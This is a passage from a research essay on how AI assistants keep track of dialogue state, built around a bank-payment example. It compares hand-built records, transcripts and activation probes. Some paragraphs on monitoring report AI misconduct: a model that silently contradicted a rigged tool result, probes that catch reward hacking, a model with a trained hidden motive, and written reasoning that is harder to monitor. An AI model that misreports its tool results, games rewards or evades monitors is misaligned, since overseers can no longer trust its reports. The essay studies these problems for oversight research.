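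The lost information may matter most for safety. Suppose the bank's customer had pasted the invoice with the comment "Not sure I recognise this company. Anyway." By turn 9 the customer has ordered the payment, and the form has a payee and an amount. "Anyway" half withdraws the doubt. A form without a field for doubts drops it, and a field marked "payee recognised: yes or no" forces a choice that the customer didn't make. A human clerk would probably slow down, and might also notice that a customer who wants to move all their savings today seems frightened, perhaps because a fraudster is on the phone. A classifier that reads the whole conversation has at least a chance of noticing too.

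A designer can add a field for free-text notes, but code can't compare a note with a payment of £450. A model has to interpret the note, so the record loses its main advantage for that field. The objection is also weaker for narrow services. A bank assistant that only makes payments can have fields for limits, payees and exceptions, because its designers know that customers will mention them. Designers of a general assistant, which may draft a letter in one turn and discuss a medical worry in the next, don't know in advance which fields it will need.

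When a form replaces the history, a missing field can be harmful. Chittepu and colleagues hid groups of fields in their learned states from the model, and success fell significantly for seven of the eight groups, by up to 36.1 percentage points. The score reflected those failures because the fields were needed to finish the task, but a score for completed payments would not reflect the loss of a customer's doubt about an invoice.

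### Errors that the system treats as facts

*Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ* (Qian, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) describes a conversation in which a user looking for a train mentions Wednesday. SimpleTOD, the language model that writes out a state before it acts, records the day correctly but adds Cambridge as the destination, which nobody has mentioned. Cambridge was the destination in about half of the train conversations in the collection, so the model had probably learned to expect it. A database query built from this state would look for trains to Cambridge, with no sign that the destination was a guess. When Qian and colleagues replaced the names in the test conversations with unfamiliar ones, the trackers' joint goal accuracy fell by 29%.

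Such errors can also cause later ones. *Rethinking Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2024) lists "serious error accumulation" among the drawbacks of systems built from separate modules. A model that rereads the transcript at every turn can also misread it, but the mistake doesn't have to carry over to the next turn.

People also made many mistakes when they filled in these forms. In MultiWOZ, the paid worker who played the computer had to update the state, search the database and write a reply after each customer turn. For *MultiWOZ 2.1* (2019), Eric, Goel and colleagues had other workers review the annotations, and the corrections changed over 32% of the state annotations across 40% of the turns. Fewer than 2% of all slot values changed, since most slots are empty at any given turn. The most common change, made 6,279 times, was from an empty slot to "don't care".

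Zang and colleagues then found values in 3,128 turns of the corrected version that didn't come from the conversation so far. Some came from the database, and others from something the worker playing the computer was about to say. They also found "inconsistent opinions" among workers about what belonged in the state, particularly about whether to include something the computer proposed and the customer accepted. Qian and colleagues compare two nearly identical conversations in which the computer suggests All Saints Church and the customer asks for more details about it. One worker recorded the church as the customer's choice, and the other left the field empty. Qian and colleagues found inconsistencies in about 70% of the conversations.

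This question is harmless when planning a sightseeing trip but not in banking. If the assistant says it will treat a payee as trusted from now on, and the customer replies "OK, what's my balance?", a clerk filling in a form with a "trusted payee" field has to decide whether the customer has granted permission.

Ye and colleagues rechecked the conversations used for tuning and testing and changed the labeled state at 41% of turns, but left the training data as it was. Eight existing trackers scored between 5 and 17 points higher on the new labels, and the best rose from 56.4% to 73.6%. Many of the errors in the earlier results were therefore labeling errors, including some of the 40% that van Niekerk and colleagues attributed to the best trackers of the time.

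These corrections are weaker evidence of deep disagreement than their size suggests, because many concern spelling, rounded times or the rules for filling in the form. When Ye and colleagues asked five computer science students to compare old and new labels for 50 conversations, the students agreed with one another almost perfectly. They preferred the new labels about 20% of the time and the old ones about 1%. People can evidently agree on a state when they have clear instructions and time to check it.

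Keeping the transcript doesn't resolve the remaining ambiguities, such as the remark about hotel internet, but it lets the system wait until it needs an answer, and a later turn may have supplied one by then. Ye and colleagues used the whole conversation to decide whether a customer who asked for "a hotel" meant a hotel or any place to stay. The students tended to judge only from the conversation up to that point, and sometimes preferred the old label.

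### Learning dialogue without a hand-built state

Bordes and colleagues tested whether a neural network could book a restaurant table without anyone designing a state for it. They used a memory network, which stores every earlier message as a list of numbers. For each reply, the network compares the latest message with the stored ones, gives the most relevant ones more weight, and may repeat this three or four times. It then picks a reply or a database query from a list of several thousand. They trained it on 1,000 example conversations for each task, none of which included a state.

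The network learned to ask for missing details and issue the right query almost perfectly, even when a simulated customer changed the request up to four times. In full conversations, it chose 96.1% of replies correctly but got every reply right in only 49.4% of conversations. Independent errors would produce roughly this gap, since conversations averaged 18 replies and .961¹⁸ is about .49. A small error rate per turn could similarly cause the bank's system to mishandle a limit in many long sessions.

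Hand-written rules scored 100% on these simulated conversations, which followed fixed patterns. On recordings of real people talking to a restaurant system, the network got 41.1% of replies right, compared with 33.3% for 28 rules that the researchers wrote for the task. Both made at least one error in every conversation. The result supports the claim that hand-built states work poorly on real language, but the network was compared with only one fairly small set of rules.

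The large language models of 2022 and 2023 could attempt the task without being trained on it. In *ChatGPT for Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking* (2023), Heck, Lubis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a description of the slots at the start of a chat, then pasted in a MultiWOZ conversation one exchange at a time and asked for any changes to the state. They didn't feed the accumulated state back to the model, although its earlier answers remained in the chat. ChatGPT got the whole state right at 31.5% of turns, while the best specialised trackers got close to 60%. The paper also reports 56.4%, an average of the more lenient scores for single domains. *Large Language Models as Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracker through Function Calling* (2024) reports a similar gap for GPT-4, which scored 38.7% overall and 62.6% averaged by domain.

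ChatGPT was better than a specialised tracker at picking out values that users stated directly. It failed to carry over about 28% of the values that the system had proposed and the user had accepted, and human workers also disagreed about such values. In another error, it wrote "high-end" where the label was "expensive". Part of its low score therefore reflects difficulty with the form, not necessarily with the conversation. ChatGPT also invented fields, mostly for things users had asked about that the prompt had not listed, such as a hotel's address. Heck and colleagues found many of these fields sensible and suggest that a model could extend a system's form as it goes along, which would partly answer the objection to fixed lists.

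Hudeček and Dušek (2023), in *Are Large Language Models All You Need for Task-Oriented Dialogue?*, tested how much a correct record helps a model that also has the conversation. At each turn, the model identified the topic, then wrote any changes to the state. A program used the state to search a database, and the model wrote its reply from the history, the state and the search results. In some runs, Hudeček and Dušek replaced the model's state with the correct one. The table gives ChatGPT's success rate, the share of conversations in which it met the user's goal.

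| Examples in the prompt | With ChatGPT's own state | With the correct state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 47% |
| Two similar conversations | 44% | 68% |

The prompt included the conversation history in every case, so a correct dialogue state helped ChatGPT even when it had the full text. But the correct state also produced the right search results, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. It also had no condition in which ChatGPT worked from the conversation alone, so it can't show whether the model would have done better without an explicit state.

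Six annotators held 25 conversations with the same system, which succeeded in 76% of them, with an average of about one clarification or correction per conversation. Hudeček and Dušek take this as a sign that scoring single turns is too rigid, because real users can correct mistakes. Users can correct a wrong restaurant because they see it before booking, but if the system forgets a payment limit, the customer has no reason to correct it until the money has gone.

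### What recent agents do

Some later systems dropped the tracker. AutoTOD, the subject of *Rethinking Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, is a single language model that follows instructions and decides when to call an outside service. *AgentTOD* (2025) criticises the older routine of extracting the user's goals and querying a database before every reply. This wastes effort when the user only says thank you, and it isn't enough when a request needs several queries in a row. *DarwinTOD* (2026) describes both systems as part of a shift towards more open and adaptive designs.

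A small explicit state reappears in these systems whenever the model calls a service, because the call has named fields. A payment call would contain the payee and the amount, £450, so code could check that the payee exists and that the account has enough money. But the call would have no field for "never send more than £200 without asking me", because the payment service doesn't need that rule to make a transfer.

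Chittepu and colleagues note that general agents also typically work from the transcript. But a good deal of research in 2025 and 2026 kept state outside it, mainly because long histories take a lot of computation and agents get stuck in them. *FlowState* (2026) describes ZipAct, which keeps separate records of the goal, the world and the constraints, and acts on these instead of the full history. LongHorizon-Harness, one of the systems that *Beyond Memory* (2026) reviews, keeps audited records of requirements, facts and finished work.

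Other designs fall between the two. *PABU* (2026) trains an agent to estimate its progress and decide which past actions and observations to keep, so its state is partly a selection from the original history. *FlowState* raises the question of how an agent can return to an earlier state, and to the evidence for it, when that state becomes relevant again. In the bank example, the record's "Ask above £200" entry would point back to turn 1. The sufficiency argument counts only against replacing the history, so it doesn't apply to such a design as long as the system keeps turn 1 and can consult it.

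### What a reader of the transcript still has to infer

The transcript also appeals to auditors because it is a complete record of what both sides said, in language anyone can read, and nobody had to decide in advance what to include. If the bank and the customer disagree about the limit, they can reread turn 1. If they had only the form, they couldn't check the clerk's conclusion.

But suppose an auditor has to decide from the transcript alone whether the assistant should have paid the £450. The limit is easy to find, but the auditor has to read every later turn to make sure the customer never changed it. The auditor also has to check what the invoice is for, because a bill from the customer's landlord might fall under the exception for "today's rent". The customer pasted the pre-approval line into a message, so it appears under the customer's speaker label, and the auditor has to recognise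 from the layout and wording that someone else wrote it.

Turn 9 is harder because careful readers may disagree about whether the order itself counts as permission. The workers who labelled MultiWOZ disagreed about simpler things. A record would have shown which interpretation the bank's system adopted, even if it was wrong. If the assistant settled any of these points before it paid, it may have done so only in its activations, in which case the transcript would contain just the order and the payment.

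## The case for reading the state out of the model

If the bank's assistant decides, without writing anything down, whether the £200 limit covers the invoice, its conclusion exists only in its activations. Supporters of the third position propose reading the conclusion from those activations, so that the bank sees the interpretation the model is using and doesn't have to keep a separate record consistent with the conversation.

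Reading the state out of the model has become more attractive as models do more of their work without writing it out. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the bank's assistant treats the line in the invoice as consent but doesn't write that down, a monitor that reads only text may not detect the problem until the payment goes out.

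### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) describe the usual way to monitor activations as training a linear probe, a logistic regression classifier that learns from labelled examples of one layer's activations.

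To build one for payment limits, the bank would collect thousands of conversations and label each according to whether a limit applies at the end. It would run the model on every conversation and save the list of numbers *h* at the last token before the model acts. It would then look for a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* that make

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

close to 1 when a limit applies and close to 0 when none does. The term *w*·*h* multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. If the total, including *b*, is 2, the probe gives a probability of .88, and if it is −2, a probability of .12. The model itself doesn't change. The bank would finally test the probe on conversations that it had not used to fit the weights.

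High accuracy on this test would show that a simple formula can predict from the activations whether a limit applies, but not that the model uses that information. If most of the conversations with limits contain the word "never", the probe may be detecting the word rather than the limit. Even if the activations do represent the limit, that representation might have no effect on payments. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change it in the activations and see whether the behaviour changes, as in the test of editing a written record from £200 to £500.

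### What is readable when the model acts

In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) tested whether models that keep no written dialogue state have something similar inside them. They used eight open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families, and conversations from MultiWOZ and the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset. Each model wrote a database query directly from the conversation. Probes read its activations at the last token before the query and at the earlier words that mentioned each value.

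The first three rows of the table show F1 scores, which combine the share of the probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. All results are for MultiWOZ.

| What the probe reads | Where it reads | Range across the eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Subject area, such as hotels | Just before the query | F1 of .926 to .976 |
| Slots the user has constrained | Just before the query | F1 of .752 to .808 |
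| Facts the user has asked for | Just before the query | F1 of .662 to .802 |
| Exact value of a slot | At the words that mention it | 96.1% to 99.3% correct |
| Exact value of a slot | Just before the query, three turns later | 18.2% to 31.3% correct |

The last two rows cover the same 3,255 cases. If payment limits behaved like these slots, a probe at turn 9 could often detect that a limit was in force, but usually not whether it was £200 or £2,000. To recover the amount, the probe would have to use the activations for turn 1.

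The model can still retrieve the value. When Dokme and Heck began the model's next output with the slot name, the same probe recovered the value 61.8% to 94.2% of the time. The models seem to retrieve a value only when they are about to write it, whereas the older belief state had every value ready before the system chose an action. A single reading before the action therefore won't give a monitor the whole state.

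Reading the state is also harder when users change their minds. In 304 cases from the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, a user replaced one value with another. Probes choosing between the two values identified the old one at its own mention 86.8% to 89.8% of the time, and the new one at its mention 88.5% to 94.1% of the time. This is unsurprising because these models process text in order, so later words can't alter the activations of earlier ones. A model could still bring the current values together at the point where it acts, but probes identified the current value there only 47.7% to 57.6% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

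Some of the models could tell which value was current even when the probe could not. Dokme and Heck also wrote pairs of conversations that contained the same two values and differed only in a final cue. They counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the valid value in both, so a model that ignored the cue would score zero. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 2.7%, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 72.1%. On the conversations that the probe got wrong, the three best models still chose correctly 76% to 82% of the time. A monitor built on this probe would often have reported confusion in a model that was about to choose the valid value. More flexible, nonlinear probes did no better.

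### Values that the user has replaced

Dokme and Heck then tested which earlier words the models use. A model draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, which they blocked for the words that had introduced a value. The rate at which the models produced the correct value fell from between 47.3% and 60.5% to between 20.2% and 23.9%. Blocking attention to unrelated words of the same length changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

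Replacing the internal content of a mention with content from a matching conversation that had a different value made the models produce the substituted value 57.5% to 67.0% of the time, up from about 10%. So the content of these mentions affects what the models write.

Dokme and Heck built 214 pairs of conversations to study values the user has since replaced. Both conversations in a pair had the same value in the same position, and only the closing cue determined whether it was still valid. The researchers measured how much blocking the mention lowered the value's log-odds against its rival. The average reduction was 14.66 when the value was still valid and 6.31 when it was not. Assuming natural logarithms, a reduction of 6.31 divides the odds by about 550. The user's correction therefore weakens the old value's influence but doesn't remove it. They point out that hiding the only mention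 of a value should make it less likely in either case, so the difference between the two figures is more informative than either alone.

An old value may keep influencing a model after the user changes it. When the user made the change, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four models showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the old mention. But the researchers blocked only the original mentions, so by then a model might have been picking up the new value from a later repetition.

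The models' own mistakes are better evidence that this matters in practice. The small Qwen model put an outdated value in its query in 28 cases, and hiding the old mention corrected 17 of them (61%). For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it corrected 47 of 121 (39%). Hiding unrelated text corrected only 7% to 11%. Suppose the bank's customer had first set a limit of £500 and then lowered it to £200. A system that used the old limit would send the £450 payment. Hiding outdated text isn't a practical safeguard, though, because the system would first have to identify which text was outdated.

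More often, a model left something out of its query altogether. Dokme and Heck sorted 687 such omissions by the small Qwen model according to what they could measure inside it:

- In 230, the probe indicated that the slot was inactive.
- In 38, the slot was active but the model favoured a wrong value.
- In 197, the slot was active and the model did not favour a wrong value, yet the query left it out.
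- In 222, the measurements were unclear.

They then added only the name of the missing slot to the query and let the model fill in the value. This fixed 93.4% of omissions where both slot and value had seemed to be in place, 47.8% where the slot had seemed inactive, and 13.2% where the model favoured a wrong value. Llama's rates were much lower but followed the same order. The researchers treat these groups as practical diagnoses rather than separate mechanisms. Still, in many failures the model had the information available but didn't put it in the query.

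### A controller that edits the query

Dokme and Heck used these findings to build the State-Action Controller, which corrects a model's query before it reaches the database. It uses a probe to decide which slots should be in the query, since the activations show this fairly well, and takes the values from the text. Suppose a user has asked for a cheap Thai restaurant in the centre, and the model's query leaves out the price. The controller works as follows:

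1. The model writes its query as usual: restaurant, Thai, centre.
2. The probe reads the activations from just before the query and gives each slot a probability that the user has constrained it.
3. The controller proposes to add any missing slot with a probability above .70 and to delete any included slot below .50. Between these thresholds, it keeps the model's choice. If the price slot gets .85, the controller proposes to add it.
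4. It cancels a deletion if the user's own messages still support that slot.
5. For an added slot, it takes the latest value that the user explicitly stated, here "cheap". It replaces a value already in the query only if a newer message gives a different one along with a recognised phrase that signals a change.
6. It checks that the edited query is valid, and otherwise runs the original.

The controller doesn't carry values over from one turn to the next, so it never builds a full belief state. It adds only 5 to 7 milliseconds per decision because it doesn't call a language model again.

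The researchers tested it with five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and 1,000 simulated users per model. Each user wanted one hotel, restaurant or attraction. For comparison, the same models wrote out the full state before each search, with either no examples or ten. As a second comparison, the researchers trained a small tracker based on T5, an older language model, on the same 22,083 decision points as the probe. The last row of the table uses queries built from the correct state.

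| Method | Queries exactly right | Tasks completed | Right queries left right | Wrong queries corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 31.8% | 27.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Model writes out the state, no examples | 35.3% | 32.8% | 50.3% | 20.9% |
| Model writes out the state, ten examples | 39.3% | 36.3% | 52.3% | 25.1% |
| Separately trained tracker | 54.9% | 37.2% | 65.4% | 40.2% |
| State-Action Controller | 62.1% | 37.1% | 96.5% | 40.1% |
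| Perfect query | 98.3% | 42.3% | – | – |

The controller nearly doubled the share of exactly correct queries, but users completed no more tasks with it than with the conventional tracker. Its main advantage is that it spoiled fewer of the model's correct queries, 3.5% compared with about a third for the tracker.

Part of this advantage probably comes from making selective edits instead of rewriting the whole query, and a designer could make selective edits without reading any activations. The researchers checked this on logged conversations by choosing the slots to edit in other ways, such as from the visible text or with shuffled probe readings. The best alternatives got 58.6% of queries exactly right for the small Qwen model and 50.9% for the small Llama model, while the controller got 70.8% and 64.0%. The probe therefore added about 12 percentage points for Qwen and 13 for Llama beyond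 what the editing procedure achieved.

Even with perfect queries, the models completed only 42.3% of tasks, so most tasks failed for reasons other than misread search constraints, such as the choice of subject area or what the model told the user after the search. The controller raised query accuracy by 30 points and task success by about 10. Perfect queries would have raised accuracy by another 36 points but success by only another 5. Dokme and Heck don't present 42.3% as a theoretical maximum, and current models, which are far stronger than these five, would probably complete more tasks given a correct query. But the bank's assistant would still fail in the same way if it read the £200 limit correctly, asked the customer to confirm, and then took an ambiguous reply for a yes.

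The controller is also weakest where the bank would need it most. It restored 83.3% of omissions where the slot and value had seemed to be in place, but only 13.1% where the model favoured a wrong value, as it would if it still favoured the old £500 limit. The experiments also tested search preferences, not prohibitions. Dokme and Heck state that they don't intend the controller as a safety mechanism for high-stakes uses.

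The gains don't seem to depend on the simulated users' artificial language. On human-written MultiWOZ conversations, the controller raised query accuracy by 15.8 points and made a correct query incorrect on about 1% of turns.

### Showing users the model's picture of them

In an earlier experiment, described in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) displayed a model's internal state on screen. They trained probes to read how Llama 2 Chat, an open model with 13 billion parameters, represented its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had language models play users with known traits, which produced 13,900 labelled conversations. To take a reading, they added an unfinished sentence to the conversation, such as "I think the age of this user is", and probed its last token. The probes were right 94% to 98%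 of the time on new synthetic conversations.

A second set of probes, trained at the end of the user's last message without the added sentence, was right 91% to 96% of the time. This suggests that the model forms its estimate even without the added sentence to prompt it.

The second set was also better at changing the model's behaviour. The researchers added a multiple of a probe's weights to the model's activations to push them towards, say, "older adult" or "adolescent". GPT-4 then had to match each of the two resulting answers to the right trait. It succeeded for 93% to 100% of questions with the second set, compared with 80% to 93% with the first. The first set was slightly better at reading the traits, so the best direction for reading a trait is not necessarily the best one for controlling it.

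The effects could be subtle. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. A user who saw only this answer would have no reason to suspect that an assumption about their income had affected it.

The dashboard, TalkTuner, showed the estimates beside the chat with a confidence percentage for each, and users could fix a trait at a value they chose. They could therefore see part of the model's implicit state and steer its replies by changing it. Nineteen people tried the dashboard. They generally appreciated seeing the estimates, which helped them expose biased behaviour and feel more in control. Almost all were students or researchers, so the study is weak evidence about how bank customers would react.

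Llama 2 is now a very old model, and probes have since moved from prototypes into regular use. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026*, an online research digest, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have developed systems in which probes that need little compute screen for dangerous requests and pass suspicious ones to a language model. These systems target misuse by users. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for a kind of misconduct by the model itself, earning reward in training by cheating on the task. None of these probes gives a bank a reading of the customer's limits, but they show that reading activations during live use is practical.

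### Translating activations into sentences

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect. An activation oracle, by contrast, is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Anthropic trained oracles to answer questions about a model's instructions, do yes-or-no classification, and predict the text before or after a given activation. In one test, the target model had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it, and the researchers asked the oracle what the word was. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method in three of four such tests.

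A provider could ask an oracle at turn 9 whether a payment limit applies, without first labelling thousands of bank conversations. But the oracle might work out the answer for itself. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several clues that a user is Irish but has not drawn that conclusion. An oracle might put the clues together and report that the model thinks the user is Irish. Similarly, it might combine traces of turns 1 and 9 and answer that the limit applies to the invoice, even though the assistant had never connected them. The bank would then not learn that its assistant had failed to reach that conclusion.

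Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove the question altogether. Their method uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbalizer receives a single activation in place of an ordinary token and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor receives only that description and tries to reproduce the original activation. The training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

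*L* = average of ‖*h* − *AR*(*z*)‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, *z* is the verbalizer's description of it, and *AR*(*z*) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor is trained to match the original activation. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards descriptions that lead to a closer reconstruction. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

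The reconstructor should be able to recover the activation from a description only if the description captures much of what the activation contains. But the main score doesn't require the description to be readable or true. In early experiments, some verbalizers began producing garbled text while their scores improved. The researchers therefore started the training with Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text, and added a penalty that helps keep the output readable. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The scores fell only slightly, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

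Two of their cases involve something like a dialogue state. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and before any plausible cue in the message, as though the model had inferred that Russian was the user's native language. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

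In the other case, a user asked the model to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and the descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it computed before calling the tool. A separate method of tracing causes inside the model supported this. A transcript would show that the answer differed from the tool's result but not where 491 came from. The bank would want the same kind of explanation if its assistant reported that a payment had succeeded after the payment service returned an error.

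The descriptions also contain invented details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, shows a description that attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a context that didn't contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than those about specifics, and that claims which recurred across several tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the descriptions became more informative.

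If a description mentioned a £2,000 payment limit, it would be fair evidence that the activation related to limits but poor evidence of the amount. Someone could check the amount against turn 1, but the transcript couldn't confirm or refute a claim in the description that the assistant regarded the invoice line as the customer's consent.

The descriptions can also miss things. In one safety test, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the descriptions of tokens right next to that statement didn't mention the suspicion. So the bank shouldn't conclude that the assistant disregarded the limit just because a description doesn't mention the limit.

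Even so, the method can help an investigator. In one exercise, an automated auditor had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with these descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

### Access, upkeep and reliability

A bank that rents a model through an online service usually receives only text. Chen and colleagues chose an open model because they needed its activations. The bank could also run an open model itself, or it could depend on the provider to read the activations and report them accurately. It can keep a written record whichever model it uses.

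Probes are also specific to a model. Dokme and Heck fitted a separate probe for each model, at a layer chosen for that model. If the bank switched to another developer's model, it would have to train and test new probes. The problem may be smaller when a developer only fine-tunes an existing model. Anthropic's oracles worked on fine-tuned versions of the models they were trained to read, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw their verbalizers transfer well between versions, although they didn't study this carefully. The choice of layer also matters for verbalizers. In the exercise with the hidden motive, a verbalizer that read activations from just before the middle of the model mentioned the motive, while one that read a later layer mentioned only some of the behaviours the motive caused.

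Probes don't entirely avoid the problem of fixed forms either. The State-Action Controller learned which slots were active from human labels of the dialogue state, so its probe covers only the slots that MultiWOZ's designers included. Detecting a customer's half-withdrawn doubt about an invoice would require its own labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tried to detect harmful text with individual components of a model. This required no labels but usually worked less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "Jacobian lens", which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In preliminary results, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions.

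Verbalizers and oracles don't need a fixed list of slots, but they take far more computation than probes. A verbalizer writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. A provider could run a probe before every payment and use the verbalizer only for disputed ones, but then the more informative tool would run only after the money had been sent.

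Lindsey reports that tools for translating activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK's AI Security Institute is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

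The most troublesome error for the bank would be a plausible but wrong reading. Suppose a monitor reports at turn 9 that the £200 limit is active, and the assistant pays anyway. The assistant may have represented the limit and failed to apply it, or the monitor may have inferred the limit from traces of turn 1 that had no effect on the assistant's decision. More readings of the same activations might not distinguish between these explanations. The provider would have to intervene on the activations, for example by strengthening the supposed representation of the limit and checking whether the assistant then asks before paying.

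## Does writing the state down make a model act on it?

A bank that can't read or alter its assistant's activations can still run a simpler test by adding the line "Ask before any payment over £200" to the text the model receives at turn 9 and seeing whether the assistant asks. Since 2025, researchers have run many very similar tests, mostly with programming, arithmetic and database tasks, because a program can mark the answers. A correct written state usually helps, but models given one still tend to do worse than they do when the user gives the whole task in a single message.

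### One task spread over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took tasks that models could already do and changed only how the user delivered them. They split each instruction into "shards", each containing one piece of information. In one arithmetic problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value by 150%, and the model has to work out his profit. In the sharded version, the user starts by saying that a friend has sold his home and asking about the profit. The user then gives the price, the repairs and the increase in value one turn at a time. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose each shard to fit what the assistant had just said.

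"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on about 100 instructions for each of six kinds of task. Average performance was 39% lower when models received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it in full at once. Rewording explains little of the drop, because models kept 95.1% of their original performance when the user sent all the pieces as a list in one message. The scoring favoured the longer conversations, since models could attempt an answer at every turn and only the best attempt counted.

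The researchers ran each conversation ten times, which let them separate a loss of ability from a loss of consistency. They define aptitude as the score at the 90th percentile of the runs, and unreliability as the distance between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

*U* = *P*₉₀ − *P*₁₀

Aptitude fell by an average of 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 90th percentile score fell from 83 to 71, and its 10th percentile score fell from 70 to 20. So if the bank tested the running example once and its assistant asked about the £450, that would be weak evidence that it would ask the next time.

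Laban and colleagues also tried two kinds of reminder. In one, the user restated every shard at the end of the conversation and asked for another attempt. In the other, the user repeated all the earlier shards at every turn, which improved results by 15–20%. Both reminders gave the models a complete and correct statement of the task, but neither restored their single-message performance. A general warning that the conversation would probably be incomplete and spread over several turns improved results by only about 1%.

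### Why models get lost

In these conversations, models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own wrong answers. *MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by replaying conversations with the same user messages but without the model's earlier replies. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from 16.8% to 54.5% on calls to outside services and from 60.2% to 78.0% on arithmetic. It rose by about 5 points on database queries and on code.

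The effect was much smaller in a wider test by Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, whose five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" in 2,973 conversations, and the average score rose by .027 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. At least one replacement helped in 63.7% of these conversations, but most replacements changed nothing. A model's own replies therefore do harm in some places, but deleting all of them can also remove useful ones. If the bank's assistant had correctly said at turn 6 that the invoice couldn't waive the limit, the bank would want to keep that reply.

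*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes models' poorer performance in multi-turn conversations to misreadings of the user. For example, a model may wrongly assume that a user who adds a detail without commenting on the last answer has accepted that answer. In the paper's system, a second model called a mediator rewrites the conversation as one complete request, and the assistant works from that request alone. GPT-5.2 averaged 92.7% on four tasks when it received the full instruction at once, 48.5% when the instruction was split across turns, and 72.6% when the mediator was added. For GPT-4o-mini, the mediator raised the average from 53.6% to 73.9%, while a memory system that retrieved facts from earlier turns reached 56.5%.

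Liu and colleagues argue that larger models alone can't close the gap, because users leave out information that no model can recover. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that the same shards, sent as one list, worked nearly as well as the original instruction. If ambiguity is the cause, it probably concerns how the user's messages relate to the assistant's replies. Another possible explanation for the mediator's success is that the assistant no longer sees the old conversation and has only the written request to act on.

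Training can reduce the problem without any external record. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to respond as it would if it could not see its own earlier replies. Its average on sharded tasks rose from 52.8% to 66.1%, while its average on full instructions barely changed (79.3% to 78.6%). The method from *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026), which guides reinforcement learning with the model's single-message answers, reached 57.6% in the same comparison. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) also rewarded models for recognising when they could not yet answer, and report an improvement from 62.6% to 75.1%. *ICPO* (2026) reports an average improvement of 75% in multi-turn conversations from training on deliberately incomplete prompts.

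Other methods change only what the model reads. *SeDT* (Setti, Rachapudi and colleagues, 2026) labelled each earlier turn with a relevance score and showed the model the labelled history before its final answer. Results improved for all nine combinations of three models and three tasks, by up to 37.7%. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the gap across 13 models by condensing the history, although summaries have their own risks.

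### When users change their minds

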